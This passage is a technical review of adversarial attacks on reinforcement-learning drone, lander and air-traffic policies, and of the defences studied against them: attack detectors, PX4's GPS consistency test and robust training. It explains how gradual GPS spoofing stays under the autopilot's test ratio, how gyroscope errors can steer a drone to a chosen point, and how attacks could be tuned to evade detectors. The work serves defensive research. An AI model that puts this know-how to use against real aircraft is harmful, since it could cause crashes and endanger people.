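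They tested it on five Atari games with half of the frames attacked, and it generally did better than three detectors borrowed from image classification. They present the results as curves, not as a single accuracy figure. They counted only attacks that changed the chosen action, which makes the task easier than Hickling and colleagues' task. Hickling and colleagues credit the method with 60 to 100% accuracy in one passage and more than 99% in another, but neither figure is a fair comparison with their own 90%.

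Frame prediction suits a game with a fixed screen and simple rules, but a drone that turns a corner sees things that no earlier frame contained. Lin and colleagues trained their predictor on a million frames per game, found that detection got worse as the predictions did, and expected difficulty in unconstrained physical settings.

The method also works poorly against some attacks in games. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it for *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* and tested it on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The method restored the full score of 21 against FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for each state. But against four attacks that reuse a perturbation from state to state, average scores ranged from −21 to 0.7. This may be because the predictor copies the repeated pattern from earlier frames into its prediction,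 though they don't test this explanation.

Their own detector, AD³, uses the policy's actions instead of the images. A policy's actions tend to follow one another in a regular pattern, which an attack disturbs. AD³ learns how often each action follows another in games without an attack, and measures how far the current game departs from those frequencies. In Pong it detected all five attacks without a false alarm. It did less well in Breakout, because attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions.

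That weakness would be worse on a drone. With the settings for Pong, AD³ raises no alarm during the first 400 steps, about 30 seconds at 13 decisions a second. A five-step attack near an obstacle would end long before the frequencies changed noticeably. AD³ also needs a short list of actions, so a designer would have to divide the drone's continuous commands into categories.

According to Hickling and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues (2018) built an attack detector for a robot finding its way across a flat map. It computes five geometric factors and estimates the probability of an attack using principal component analysis (PCA), a method that reduces many measurements to a few combinations. Xiang and colleagues report a precision of about 70%. Hickling and colleagues list this below their own accuracies of 80% and 91%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because precision is the share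 of alarms that are real and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. As the calculation above shows, a detector can have high accuracy and very low precision.

### A similar detector for a Mars landing

*Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024) applies the LSTM approach to a simulated spacecraft that lands using a camera. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.) The spacecraft's network condenses the images into 16 numbers and controls thrust in three directions, so each decision gives 3 × 16 SHAP values. The LSTM runs through the three directions of thrust instead of through time, so it can classify a single step without waiting for ten.

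The detector reached 97.16% accuracy on a test set of 12,000 samples. Wang and Aouf then ran it during 30 simulated landings at each attack strength. The FGSM attack began at a random step and lasted up to 30 steps.

| Attack strength ε | Successful landings | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100% | 84.0% |
| 5/255 | 40% | 98.94% |
| 10/255 | 20% | 99.39% |
| 15/255 | 3.33% | 99.76% |
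| 20/255 | 0% | 99.64% |

The detector did worst against the attack that did no harm. This supports Hickling and colleagues' suggestion that an attack is hard to detect when it hardly changes the decision, and it makes the missed attacks less worrying. (The paper gives the average landing rate as 48.67%, but its own rows average 32.67%.)

The results also imply a false alarm rate far below 10%. If half of the frames at ε = 15/255 were clean, the total error of 0.24% means that at most 0.48% of clean frames caused an alarm. If one frame in a thousand were attacked, at least about one alarm in six would be real. But Wang and Aouf trained and tested the detector on the same attack method at the same five strengths, so they measured how well it recognises a familiar attack.

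### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these detectors was tested against perturbations designed to evade it. Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the policy but not the defence. They argued that an attacker who also had to fool the predictor would need to alter more frames, making the attack easier to spot. Tekgul and colleagues' test makes that argument less convincing, because attacks that altered frame after frame defeated the method without being designed to. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about AD³ could strike less often, but would do less damage. Hickling and colleagues left attacks on their detectors to future work.

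Such tests can overturn a good result, as Xie and colleagues showed by optimising their umbrella pattern against PercepGuard. Explanations can also be manipulated. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who changed the explanation of a network's output almost arbitrarily while keeping the output nearly constant.

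An attacker targeting a drone, by contrast, must change the planner's command without making the explanation look suspicious. The explanation can't stay the same, because the SHAP values must add up to the new command. But it only has to resemble one from ordinary flight, where a drone often has good reason to turn sharply. An attacker who knew both networks could search for a perturbation that makes the planner turn the wrong way and keeps the detector's score low. Keeping the score low would rule out some perturbations and probably weaken the attack, but the published tests don't show by how much.

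*Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes a more basic limit on detection. It constructs attacks on sequential decision-makers that stay statistically undetectable even when the attacker can make large changes. If the observations under attack follow the same probabilities as those in ordinary operation, no test on them can do better than guessing. This limit also applies to SHAP values, because they come from the same observations. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach could still reveal the attack. To attack a drone this way, the attacker would need a very good model of what the drone normally senses and would have to keep a long series of depth images consistent.

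The drone and landing detectors date from 2022 to 2024, and more recent work covers other attacks. *PolicyGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors, triggers that an attacker plants during training. It assigns an uncertainty score to each time step, so it can in principle react during an attack, as a drone's detector must. Its tests use Atari games and two-player contests. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a new attack and runs two general detectors on 1,000 altered states from each of several attack methods. One detector measures how far a state lies from natural ones, and the other measures how unevenly an attack affects the layers of the network. The paper reports that its attack evades both, but it appears to run the detectors only on finished perturbations. That would be a milder test of the detectors than optimising the attack against them.

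### After the alarm

Hickling and colleagues' procedure stops the drone when the score exceeds 0.5, and they admit there is no real recourse after that. A quadcopter can hover, so stopping is safer than flying on towards a wall. But with 1.3 false alarms a second, it would hardly move. An attacker who only wanted to keep the drone from reaching its goal could also set off the alarm with a perturbation too weak to steer it.

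A spacecraft can't stop during its descent, and Wang and Aouf leave the response to a detected attack to future work. Tekgul and colleagues suspend the game and count it as not lost, but a drone in the air can suspend its flight only if it can hover or land safely. In Lin and colleagues' method, the policy continues with the predicted frame in place of the observed one, and it kept much of its score even when a large share of the frames were under attack. On a drone, the predictions would become less reliable the longer the alarm lasted, because the predictor would have fewer trustworthy frames to work from.

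The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the drone responds to them. A designer can tolerate many more if an alarm only makes the drone slow down and check a second distance sensor than if it ends the flight. Other defences keep the drone flying after an alarm by switching to another policy or correcting the command.

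## False GPS positions fed to a single drone

Jung and colleagues falsified the drone's position and left its depth images unchanged. They used the AirSim simulator to train the target, a TD3 policy that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. They write that nobody had previously made a drone with this kind of planner collide by falsifying its position.

### Why the drone hits an obstacle that its camera sees

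A false position changes both the distance and the bearing to the goal, because software computes them from the estimated position:

distance = length of (goal − estimated position)

bearing = direction of (goal − estimated position) − heading

Suppose a drone is facing north and its goal is 60 metres north and 5 metres west of it. The goal lies 4.8 degrees to the left. If a false GPS position puts the drone 20 metres east of the goal instead of 5, the computed bearing becomes 18.4 degrees to the left, while the computed distance increases only from 60.2 to 63.2 metres. The same false offset has a larger effect near the goal. With 20 metres left to fly north, it changes the bearing from 14 to 45 degrees.

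In a much simplified planner, the late layers that combine the bearing with the image features might compute

turn = image term + 0.03 × bearing

with positive values for a right turn. An obstacle on the left gives an image term of 0.4. With the true bearing of −4.8 degrees, the turn command is 0.4 − 0.14 = 0.26, which takes the drone away from the obstacle. With the false bearing of −18.4 degrees, it is 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15, and the drone turns towards the obstacle. The image term is the same in both cases.

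A false distance can also make a goal behind an obstacle appear to be in front of it. Jung and colleagues point out that the bearing alone doesn't tell the planner which is the case. If a wall is 20 metres ahead and the goal is 60 metres ahead, the drone has to go round the wall. But if a false position makes the goal appear to be only 15 metres ahead, the right response to the inputs is to fly straight on, towards the wall.

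A real network can learn to let a nearby obstacle override the goal, rather than adding its inputs in fixed proportions. Training encourages this because crashes reduce reward and goals often lie behind obstacles. Jung and colleagues blame the shared layers, but they don't compare their planner with one that avoids obstacles in a separate part of the network, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from the design and how much from the training.

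### The autopilot's consistency test

A false position reaches the planner only if the state estimator accepts it. In one dimension, the weight K that the extended Kalman filter gives to the gap between a GPS reading and its own prediction is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the reading. The noisier the GPS is compared with the prediction, the less each reading moves the estimate.

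According to Jung and colleagues, the PX4 autopilot turns the gap into a test ratio and ignores the reading if the ratio exceeds 1. A common form of such a test is

test ratio = gap² / (g² × (P + R))

where g is the number of standard deviations that the designer is willing to tolerate.

One second ago, a drone flying at 10 metres per second was at the 100-metre mark, so the filter predicts that it is now at 110 metres. The prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the GPS reading has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so P = 1, R = 4 and K = 0.2. With g = 3, the filter accepts any GPS reading within about 6.7 metres of the prediction.

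| GPS reading | Gap | Test ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 m, ordinary error | 2 m | 0.09 | 110.4 m |
| 130 m, sudden false jump | 20 m | 8.9 | 110 m, reading ignored |
| 113 m, small false shift | 3 m | 0.2 | 110.6 m |

The filter can't distinguish the small false shift from an ordinary error of 3 metres. A stricter test would reject more genuine readings. If errors follow a normal distribution, the filter would reject about a third of them with g = 1, compared with 0.3% with g = 3.

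The filter also bases its next prediction on the 110.6-metre estimate, which the false reading has already shifted. Ordinary GPS errors fall in different directions and largely cancel out over time, but an attacker can make every false reading err in the same direction, so the total error can grow well beyond the 6.7 metres the test allows for any one reading.

### The two collision experiments

In their first experiment, Jung and colleagues assumed that the autopilot accepts any position. The attacker runs the policy on many possible false positions and picks one that makes the policy steer the drone into an obstacle. This search needs no gradient, because a position on a flat map is only two numbers, compared with 163,840 pixels in Hickling and colleagues' depth image. But the attacker must have the policy's weights and know the drone's true position and current depth image. In the flight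 that the paper plots, the drone reached its goal without the attack, but under attack it reversed course and crashed.

Before the second experiment, they measured how far false readings could move PX4's estimate. They ran PX4 in a different simulator, Gazebo, and inserted the false values between the simulated sensors and the autopilot. The estimate drifted tens of metres from the true position while the test ratio stayed below 1. The paper gives two drift speeds, one ten times the other. The smaller one fits the total drift in the plot, and they used it afterwards.

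In another AirSim test, the attacker could shift the position fed to the planner by only a small amount at each decision. It always shifted the position in the same direction rather than searching for the most damaging position. The obstacle was 100 metres from the start, and the goal was 150 metres away, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. The drone crashed in both cases.

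Jung and colleagues plot example flights but give no success rate or number of flights for either experiment. The plots show that such collisions can happen with this policy on this map, but not how often. A planner that crashed in one attacked flight out of fifty could produce the same plots. The paper also includes no flight with random position errors of the same size. Ordinary GPS drift between tall buildings might cause some of the same crashes.

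The policy and PX4 never ran together either, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of connecting them. In a combined system, the drone would turn in response to the false position, its motion sensors would register the turn, and the filter would compare the next GPS reading with a prediction based on that turn. The test ratio might stay low throughout, but the separate experiments can't confirm that.

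The second attacker needs to know where the drone, the obstacle and the goal are, because the direction of the shift depends on the positions of the obstacle and the goal. The paper understates this requirement when it concludes that the attacker needs to know only the drone's position. Someone watching a delivery drone can see the building in front of it, but would have to guess the delivery address.

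### Predicting the depth image

The attacker in the first experiment has to infer the depth image from the drone's position and orientation. Jung and colleagues don't test whether that is possible, but figures in Han and Kim's *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* allow a rough check. The paper cites measurements by Li and colleagues, who tracked a quadcopter through a telephoto lens from 20 to 52 metres away, and converts them into typical errors of about 0.3 metres in position and 1 degree in orientation along each axis.

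An error of 0.3 metres changes the predicted depth of a long wall 10 metres ahead by 3% and leaves the rest of the picture much the same. A sideways error of 0.3 metres displaces a pole 30 centimetres wide by its full width, so the attacker's predicted image has the pole where the real image has open space. The 1-degree error in orientation shifts everything 10 metres away by about another 17 centimetres.

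Delay adds to this, because a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers half a metre between decisions, which is more than the tracking error. The attacker would also need a three-dimensional model of the area that included parked vans, scaffolding and trees in leaf.

The predicted image doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the policy gives roughly the same command for it as for the real one. That seems plausible near broad walls, but it probably fails among poles, branches and cables. Running the policy on both images and comparing the commands would test this. The second attack avoids the problem because it doesn't use the image.

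### Attacks on conventional autopilots

State estimators are vulnerable whether or not the planner that uses their output is learned. Two lines of work use reinforcement learning to attack conventional autopilots.

In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), Erba, Castellanos and colleagues trained a policy to choose when to interrupt the data from a drone's motion sensors. The estimator needs fresh data for its predictions, so stale readings can do damage even if they were correct when taken. Erba, Castellanos and colleagues later presented the approach in *ConfuSense* as an attack that reconfigures the sensors. According to Han and Kim, the attack can push a drone roughly to the left or right but can't steer it to a chosen place.

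Han and Kim's attack adds a small error to the readings of the gyroscope, which measures how fast the drone rotates. These readings go straight to the controller that keeps the drone level, and it reacts at once. The estimator can correct the error only after its effects appear. The false rotation rate tilts the drone, the tilt makes it accelerate, and eventually its estimated position differs from the GPS position. The estimator can detect an accelerometer error much sooner, because GPS also measures speed and the estimator can compare the two directly.

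To measure the difference, they attacked a hovering drone in simulation, 50 times through each sensor, and matched the errors so that both had the same physical effect in the first second. The estimator began to correct the accelerometer error after 0.14 seconds and the gyroscope error after 2.46 seconds. The accelerometer error moved the drone at most 2.2 metres, while the gyroscope error moved it about 400 metres.

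A constant error stops working once the estimator has learned it, so the attacker has to keep changing it. Han and Kim trained a policy to do this. During training, its critic received the autopilot's internal data, but the actor received only what an outside observer could measure. In 85.1% of 1,200 simulated flights, the policy brought a drone from 220 metres away to within 10 metres of a chosen point, measured horizontally. The best of three simpler attacks, which recalculated the error every second from the drone's position and heading, succeeded in 20.8% of 24 flights. Without retraining, the policy also worked on ArduPilot, another widely used autopilot, with success rates from 54.2% to 87.5% on nine types of aircraft.

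Han and Kim then flew two real quadcopters seven times in all, in gusts of up to 7.9 metres per second, towards a point about 52 metres away. All seven flights ended within 10 metres of it. Software on the drone's own radio link added the error to the gyroscope readings, and the attacking policy, retrained for the purpose, used data from the drone's own sensors. The flights therefore confirm that the autopilot responds to a gyroscope error in reality much as it does in simulation, but not that an outsider could produce the error or measure the drone's motion well enough. Han and Kim call their result an upper bound.

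These failures did not depend on the victim's route or its planner. A drone that followed a perfect A* path would have the same estimator and controller. A classical planner lacks the particular weakness that Jung and colleagues exploited, since it doesn't mix the goal's bearing with image features in one set of learned weights, but a false position still gives it wrong information about where the obstacles are. Han and Kim left out drones that navigate by camera, so the effect of their attack on a learned planner with a depth camera is unknown.

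### Comparing GPS with other sensors

Researchers disagree about how easy GPS spoofing is to detect. Han and Kim call it trivially detectable by modern drones, because sudden jumps in position conflict with the motion sensors' readings and many receivers raise their own alarm. Jung and colleagues describe spoofing as easily feasible. They moved the position estimate gradually, so there was no jump to detect, and they inserted the false values after a receiver would have checked the signal. Their experiment is evidence about PX4's test ratio, but not about how a receiver would react.

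A detector can also look at many readings together. In the example above, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres when nobody interferes. Averaging 25 independent gaps reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 metres. A single gap of 3 metres therefore passes, but an average gap of 3 metres over 25 readings is more than six standard deviations from zero. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) notes that most existing drones carry an anomaly detector, for example a χ² (chi-squared) detector, which takes a related approach by comparing the squared gaps with their expected size. Jung and colleagues report only the test ratio, so a detector that averages might have caught their attack.

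An attacker can respond with smaller shifts, and theory suggests this could work. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) shows that an attacker who controls the GPS readings of a quadcopter with only GPS and motion sensors can push it arbitrarily far off course without any detector being able to identify the attack. The attacker doesn't need a model of the drone. The proof requires the control system to be incrementally exponentially stable, which roughly means that two flights with the same instructions but different starting points quickly converge. Designers want this property because it lets a drone recover from a gust of wind.

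The result doesn't cover a drone with another sensor that measures movement independently, such as a camera. Software can follow fixed points from one image to the next to work out which way the drone is moving, then compare that direction with the GPS track. If a drone flies north at 10 metres per second while its false positions also drift east at 2 metres per second, the GPS track points about 11 degrees away from the direction measured by the camera. With a single camera, this comparison works only for direction, because a near scene passing slowly looks the same as a distant one passing fast. The comparison would therefore miss a false drift straight ahead or back.

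The drones in this literature carry a depth sensor, which supplies the missing scale. If a wall was 30 metres ahead and is now 20 metres ahead, the drone has moved 10 metres towards it, whatever the GPS reading. The depth images in Jung and colleagues' experiment didn't prevent the collision, but a separate program might still expose the false position by using them to measure movement. The planner itself can't be expected to make this comparison, because it isn't rewarded for doing so. The method doesn't work high above open ground or water, where the sensor has nothing within range.

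Position estimates from a camera also drift. If their error grows by 1 metre for every 100 metres flown, a false GPS position that drifts more slowly than that is hard to tell from the camera's own error. After a kilometre, the GPS position could be off by 10 metres, enough to put a drone on the wrong side of a street. Comparing GPS with the camera therefore limits how fast an attacker can shift the drone's estimated position, but doesn't rule out the attack.

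Checking the GPS position also does little against errors in other sensors. Han and Kim ran their gyroscope attack against a published detector that tests whether a drone's movements fit its commands. The attack succeeded in 21 of 24 simulated flights, and the detector raised an alarm in only 5 of those 21. In their main simulations, the autopilot's emergency modes came on in about a fifth of the flights, but switched off after 2.1 seconds on average, and the attack continued.

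A drone that correctly detects false GPS positions still needs another way to locate itself. Once it ignores GPS, it has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements, and small errors grow quickly. An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × 60² = 90 metres after a minute. A camera slows this growth considerably. Without one, the drone's estimates of the distance and bearing to its goal soon become as wrong as an attacker could have made them, although the attacker no longer controls the direction of the error.

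## Corrupted position reports in shared air traffic

Drones sharing airspace rely on the positions they report to each other. Radar provides an independent check on airliners' positions, but small drones broadcast their own GPS positions through Remote ID, a scheme set out in US aviation rules. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, studied what happens when GPS fails for many drones at once, leaving each drone with false positions for itself and all its neighbours.

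The drones follow fixed routes and share one policy. Once a second, the policy slows each drone by 2.57 metres per second (5 knots), speeds it up by the same amount, or holds its speed. It controls when a drone reaches a crossing but not the drone's route, so it does only part of a path planner's job.

### An earlier attack on conflict resolution

Research on such attacks began with a simpler case, in which a trained policy steered one aircraft across a flat map while 3 to 25 others flew fixed routes (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*). One network estimated how well each action served the goal, and another estimated how safe it was. With ten other aircraft on the map, the steered aircraft collided in 2.0% of 500 test cases, compared with 11.8 to 15% under three other designs.

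Wang and colleagues then used FGSM to alter the policy's observations and push the policy away from the action that its safety network preferred. They attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action, a timing rule that Lin and colleagues had tried on video games. Attacking 25% of the steps caused as many collisions as attacking every step.

The same well-timed attack had little effect on the three weaker designs, and Wang and colleagues concluded that a better policy can be more vulnerable. But the attack used the victim's own value estimates to set its timing and direction, so poor estimates also weakened the attack. The weaker designs might be just as vulnerable to an attacker with better estimates.

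### The corruption model

In Zongo and colleagues' model, an observation is a table with one row for the drone itself and one for each of up to five neighbours within 500 metres. Each row holds two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action, which makes up to 36 numbers. With probability 1 − R, the drone receives the true table S. With probability R, it receives a false table Ξ, in which every entry must stay within a fixed bound of the truth:

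|Ξ − S| ≤ κ

In the simulations, the bound κ is 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. Signal reflections between tall buildings cause position errors of 10 to 60 metres, so the position bound is at the upper end of the errors that occur without an attacker.

The adversary looks for the false table with the lowest value V(Ξ). V is the critic's estimate of the return from a given state if the policy chooses the actions. An exact search would be slow, so Zongo and colleagues treat V as a straight line near the true table. For a small change δ,

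V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + Σ δᵢ · ∂V/∂Sᵢ

Each term of the sum contains only one entry of the table, so the adversary can minimise the terms separately. As in FGSM, only the sign of each gradient matters, but each entry moves by its own bound instead of a common ε. This gives

Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The minus sign is there because the adversary wants V to fall, whereas FGSM raises a loss. Entry i lowers V by κᵢ times the size of its gradient, so the predicted loss is

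Σ κᵢ |∂V/∂Sᵢ|

If two coordinates have bounds of 30 metres and gradients of 0.02 and −0.01 per metre, the adversary shifts the first by −30 metres and the second by +30 metres. The predicted loss is 30 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.9. A near miss, which the paper defines as two drones within 100 metres of each other, reduces the reward by about 1 point, so the false table makes the situation look worse by almost the equivalent of one near miss.

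### When the approximation fails

If the gradient of V changes smoothly, the error in the worst-case value is at most

(L/2) · ‖κ‖²

where L limits how fast the gradient can change and ‖κ‖² is the sum of the squared bounds. In the example, ‖κ‖² is 30² + 30² = 1,800. With L = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.09, a tenth of the predicted loss. Doubling the bounds to 60 metres doubles the predicted loss to 1.8 but quadruples the possible error to 0.36.

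Many networks are piecewise linear. Their gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the edges, so no finite L holds across an edge. For these networks, Zongo and colleagues give a second limit on the error, G·‖κ‖, where G is the largest difference between the gradient at the true table and the gradient anywhere within the bounds. If the bounds contain no edge, G is 0 and the formula is exact. Otherwise the possible error shrinks only in proportion to κ.

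The formula can then give a poor position. Suppose V has a gradient of 0.02 per metre at the true position, but the gradient changes to −0.03 at 10 metres to the left. Moving left lowers V by 0.2 over the first 10 metres, to its lowest point, and then raises it by 0.6 over the next 20. The formula predicts that V is 0.6 lower at 30 metres to the left, but it is actually 0.4 higher there than at the true position.

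V probably has a valley like this wherever a shifted drone would pass close to another one. With bounds of 60 metres, two drones can each appear 60 metres closer to the other along one axis. This changes the apparent gap between them by 120 metres, more than the distance that defines a near miss. Zongo and colleagues don't check the formula against a slower search, so it isn't known how often the formula misses the lowest value.

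### A penalty for inconsistent choices

Zongo and colleagues first trained a policy with PPO on true observations and froze a copy, which they call the teacher. They then trained the policy further on corrupted observations, with R between 0 and 0.5. Because the adversary used the teacher's critic throughout, it didn't change as the policy learned. Rewards depended on the drones' true positions, because these determine whether drones come too close to each other.

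This second phase added two penalties based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities q departs from another set p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Suppose the policy slows down, holds speed and speeds up with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% on the true table. If the false table changes these to 65%, 22% and 13%, the divergence is 0.007. If it changes them to 20%, 30% and 50%, the divergence is 0.63. The invariance penalty is the average divergence between the policy's choices on the true table and on Ξ. The anchor penalty is the divergence between the teacher's choices and the new policy's choices on true tables.

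The anchor discourages a policy from making the same choice whatever it observes, which would avoid the invariance penalty entirely. When Zongo and colleagues removed the anchor, the drones had many near misses even with no corruption. When they kept only the anchor, performance fell sharply beyond R ≈ 0.5. The invariance penalty therefore seems to matter mostly under heavy corruption.

They also prove a bound. If the average divergence is at most B, acting on the false table costs at most Q_max·√(2B) per decision on average, where Q_max is the largest possible size of Q. Over the whole flight, the loss is at most

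γR/(1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B)

With γ = 0.99 as in the paper, R = 0.35 and B = 0.005, the bound is about 3.5 Q_max. But the return can't fall by more than 2 Q_max, the difference between its highest and lowest possible values, so the bound is informative at this level of corruption only if B is below about 0.0017. The paper doesn't report B for its trained policy.

### The traffic simulation

The simulated airspace has two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross once and later merge. Drones enter each route at random times, at least 30 seconds apart, and cruise at 20 metres per second, so drones on the same route stay at least 600 metres apart unless one changes speed. Most conflicts probably arise where the routes meet. Zongo and colleagues compared their robust policy with the teacher over 100 episodes at each level of corruption.

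The teacher and the robust policy both had few near misses when the observations were true. As the share of corrupted observations (R) rose, the teacher's near misses stayed close to zero up to R ≈ 0.25 and the robust policy's up to R ≈ 0.35. Robust training therefore extended the safe range by about 10 percentage points. It helped much more under heavy corruption. At R = 0.95, the teacher had about 18 near misses per episode and the robust policy about 5. The abstract reports "near-zero collision rates under corruption levels up to 35%", but the experiment counted near misses, not collisions.

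In the model, corruption in one second is independent of corruption in the next. A drone receives five false tables in a row only 0.5% of the time at R = 0.35, but 77% of the time at R = 0.95. At the lower rate, a true table usually comes soon enough for the policy to correct a bad choice. A real spoofer would more likely pull the position steadily in one direction, as Jung and colleagues did. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. An autopilot's consistency test is also good at rejecting a position that jumps 60 metres and returns a second later.

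The adversary can distort positions more freely than a shared GPS fault could. A fault that moved every reported position 60 metres east would leave the distances between the drones correct. The adversary computes a separate false table for each drone, so two drones can receive different positions for the same neighbour, although a broadcast carries the same position to everyone.

Zongo and colleagues also didn't compare their method with another form of robust training. Their experiment shows that training on corrupted observations helps, but they concede that it doesn't show their formula to be better than a slower search for the worst case, or than random noise.

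### False danger and hidden danger

The reward penalises closeness, so an adversary that picks the false table with the lowest value will usually make other drones appear too close. This can do harm, for instance if a drone brakes unnecessarily just ahead of another one at a merge. But a false table that hides a real danger may do more harm.

Suppose another drone is 150 metres away and approaching, and the bounds allow it to appear anywhere from 30 to 270 metres away. The numbers here are invented:

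| Apparent distance | Value of the false table | Policy's choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −1.5 | Slow down | −0.2 |
| 270 m | −0.1 | Hold speed | −1.2 |

An adversary that minimises V(Ξ) makes the other drone appear 30 metres away. The policy then slows down, which is the right response to the real situation. Making the drone appear 270 metres away is more harmful, because the policy keeps its speed and the drones come too close.

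To find the most harmful table, the adversary has to combine the policy's choices on the false table with their consequences in the true state, and minimise

Σ π(u|Ξ) · Q(S, u)

where π(u|Ξ) is the probability of action u given the false table. This is how an attack works in the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The adversary changes what the policy observes, the policy acts on that, and the world moves on from its true state. Zongo and colleagues cite this model and describe the attack in the same way, but then minimise V(Ξ).

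Zhang and colleagues warn against this step because V(Ξ) is the value of being in the false state, not of acting on it in the true one. Their experiments suggest that the difference can be large. A simulated two-legged walker trained with PPO earned an average reward of 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 when the adversary minimised V, and 914 when the adversary estimated the consequences of the walker's actions. On a one-legged hopper, minimising V lowered the reward from 3,168 to 1,799, and the second attack lowered it to 779.

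Training on the weaker attack didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues used this attack during half of the walker's training, the reward fell below zero even with no attack. Zongo and colleagues' policy didn't collapse like this, perhaps because the anchor kept it close to a working teacher.

### How far the penalty covers hidden danger

Zhang and colleagues also penalise inconsistent choices, but they consider every observation within the bounds and penalise the largest difference. Their theorem limits the loss under the best possible attack:

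loss ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

Here s is any true state, ŝ is any false observation allowed for it, and D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities for s and ŝ. The constant α is very large, and with γ = 0.99 the theorem is informative only if D stays below about 1%. But the penalty covers false observations that leave out a real danger as well as those that show a nonexistent one. With the penalty, the walker still earned a reward of 2,468 under the strongest of five attacks.

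Zongo and colleagues' penalty covers only one false table for each true one. If a policy brakes whether a neighbour appears 150 or 30 metres away, the penalty is zero, even if the policy would speed up when the neighbour appears 270 metres away.

For small errors, though, the KL divergence near the true table is almost the same for a change δ and for its opposite, −δ. So a policy that hardly reacts to the most alarming small change will also hardly react to the opposite change, which is roughly the most reassuring one. This symmetry is probably not reliable for errors as large as 60 metres.

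The paper also mixes up the two kinds of loss in its bound on the whole flight. A policy that ignored its observations would have B = 0, so the bound would be zero, and false tables could do it no harm. But the paper's definition of robust value includes V(Ξ), which is lower than the value of the true table, so the policy would still lose something by that definition. The proof adds up the harm done by wrong actions, so it supports a bound on that harm but not on the robust value that the paper defines.

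Training largely avoids the confusion because the simulator rewards the policy for what actually happens after it acts on false position reports. However, the policy trains mostly on false reports of danger.

### A test with hidden danger

In a follow-up, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) used an adversary that makes other drones appear farther away and less likely to converge. The error is present every second, and R now sets its size. At R = 0.5, for example, each coordinate can be off by up to 30 metres. In tests with about 65 aircraft per episode, a policy trained only on true observations had 0.02 near misses per episode without errors and 0.67 at R = 1.

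Their defence makes the policy respond to a worst-case version of the reported traffic. Before the policy acts, a filter shifts the aircraft's reported positions towards each other by up to 42 metres per coordinate and adjusts their speeds so that they close faster. Averaged over all error sizes, near misses fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. When the reports had no errors, near misses rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, but that is about 2 against 8 over 100 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance.

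The filter is designed to do roughly what the adversary in the first paper does, and it makes the drones safer when real danger is hidden. That supports the objection to minimising V, but it doesn't show which attack is worse. In the first paper, an adversary that mostly invented danger caused about 18 near misses per episode at R = 0.95, far more than the 0.67 here. The two corruption models differ too much for a direct comparison, since the errors in the first paper come and go and also affect heading. Neither paper tests both adversaries against the same policy, or the robust policy against hidden danger.

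Zongo and Wei also tried overriding the policy's command whenever it broke a safety rule based on distance and closing speed, but this made almost no difference. They suggest this is because the rule looks only one second ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. The filter on observations protects poorly if the real error is much larger than the designer assumed, and an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat it by making a head-on approach look like a crossing.

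### Stronger training and stronger tests

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applied Zhang and colleagues' penalty to a shared policy that moves four robots across an 8 × 8 grid. The attack aims to change each robot's preferred move, regardless of whether the false observations make the situation look safe or dangerous. Without robust training, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals on clean observations, but only 2.5% did under the strongest attack, because one robot's wrong move blocks the others. Training with the penalty and attacked inputs raised success under that attack to 59.2%. A further stage that rewarded stable choices under random noise raised it to 77.5%, while 95.0% of the robots reached their goals on clean observations.

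Ahmed also computed the training attacks from a frozen network, as Zongo and colleagues did. When the attacker changed along with the policy, the policy's choices soon became nearly deterministic. The grid results don't apply directly to GPS errors, because the attack slightly alters a small map of nearby cells, not a drone's reported position.

The adversary can also be trained by reinforcement learning, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes. It is rewarded for whatever reward the victim loses, so it learns from real consequences and can hide danger if that works best. It can also plan over many steps, whereas the formula treats each second separately. Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation, according to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026). The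 method in that paper avoids most of the extra computation by reusing ordinary training flights. It gives more weight to the actions that an attack would make more likely, and uses them to estimate the return under attack.

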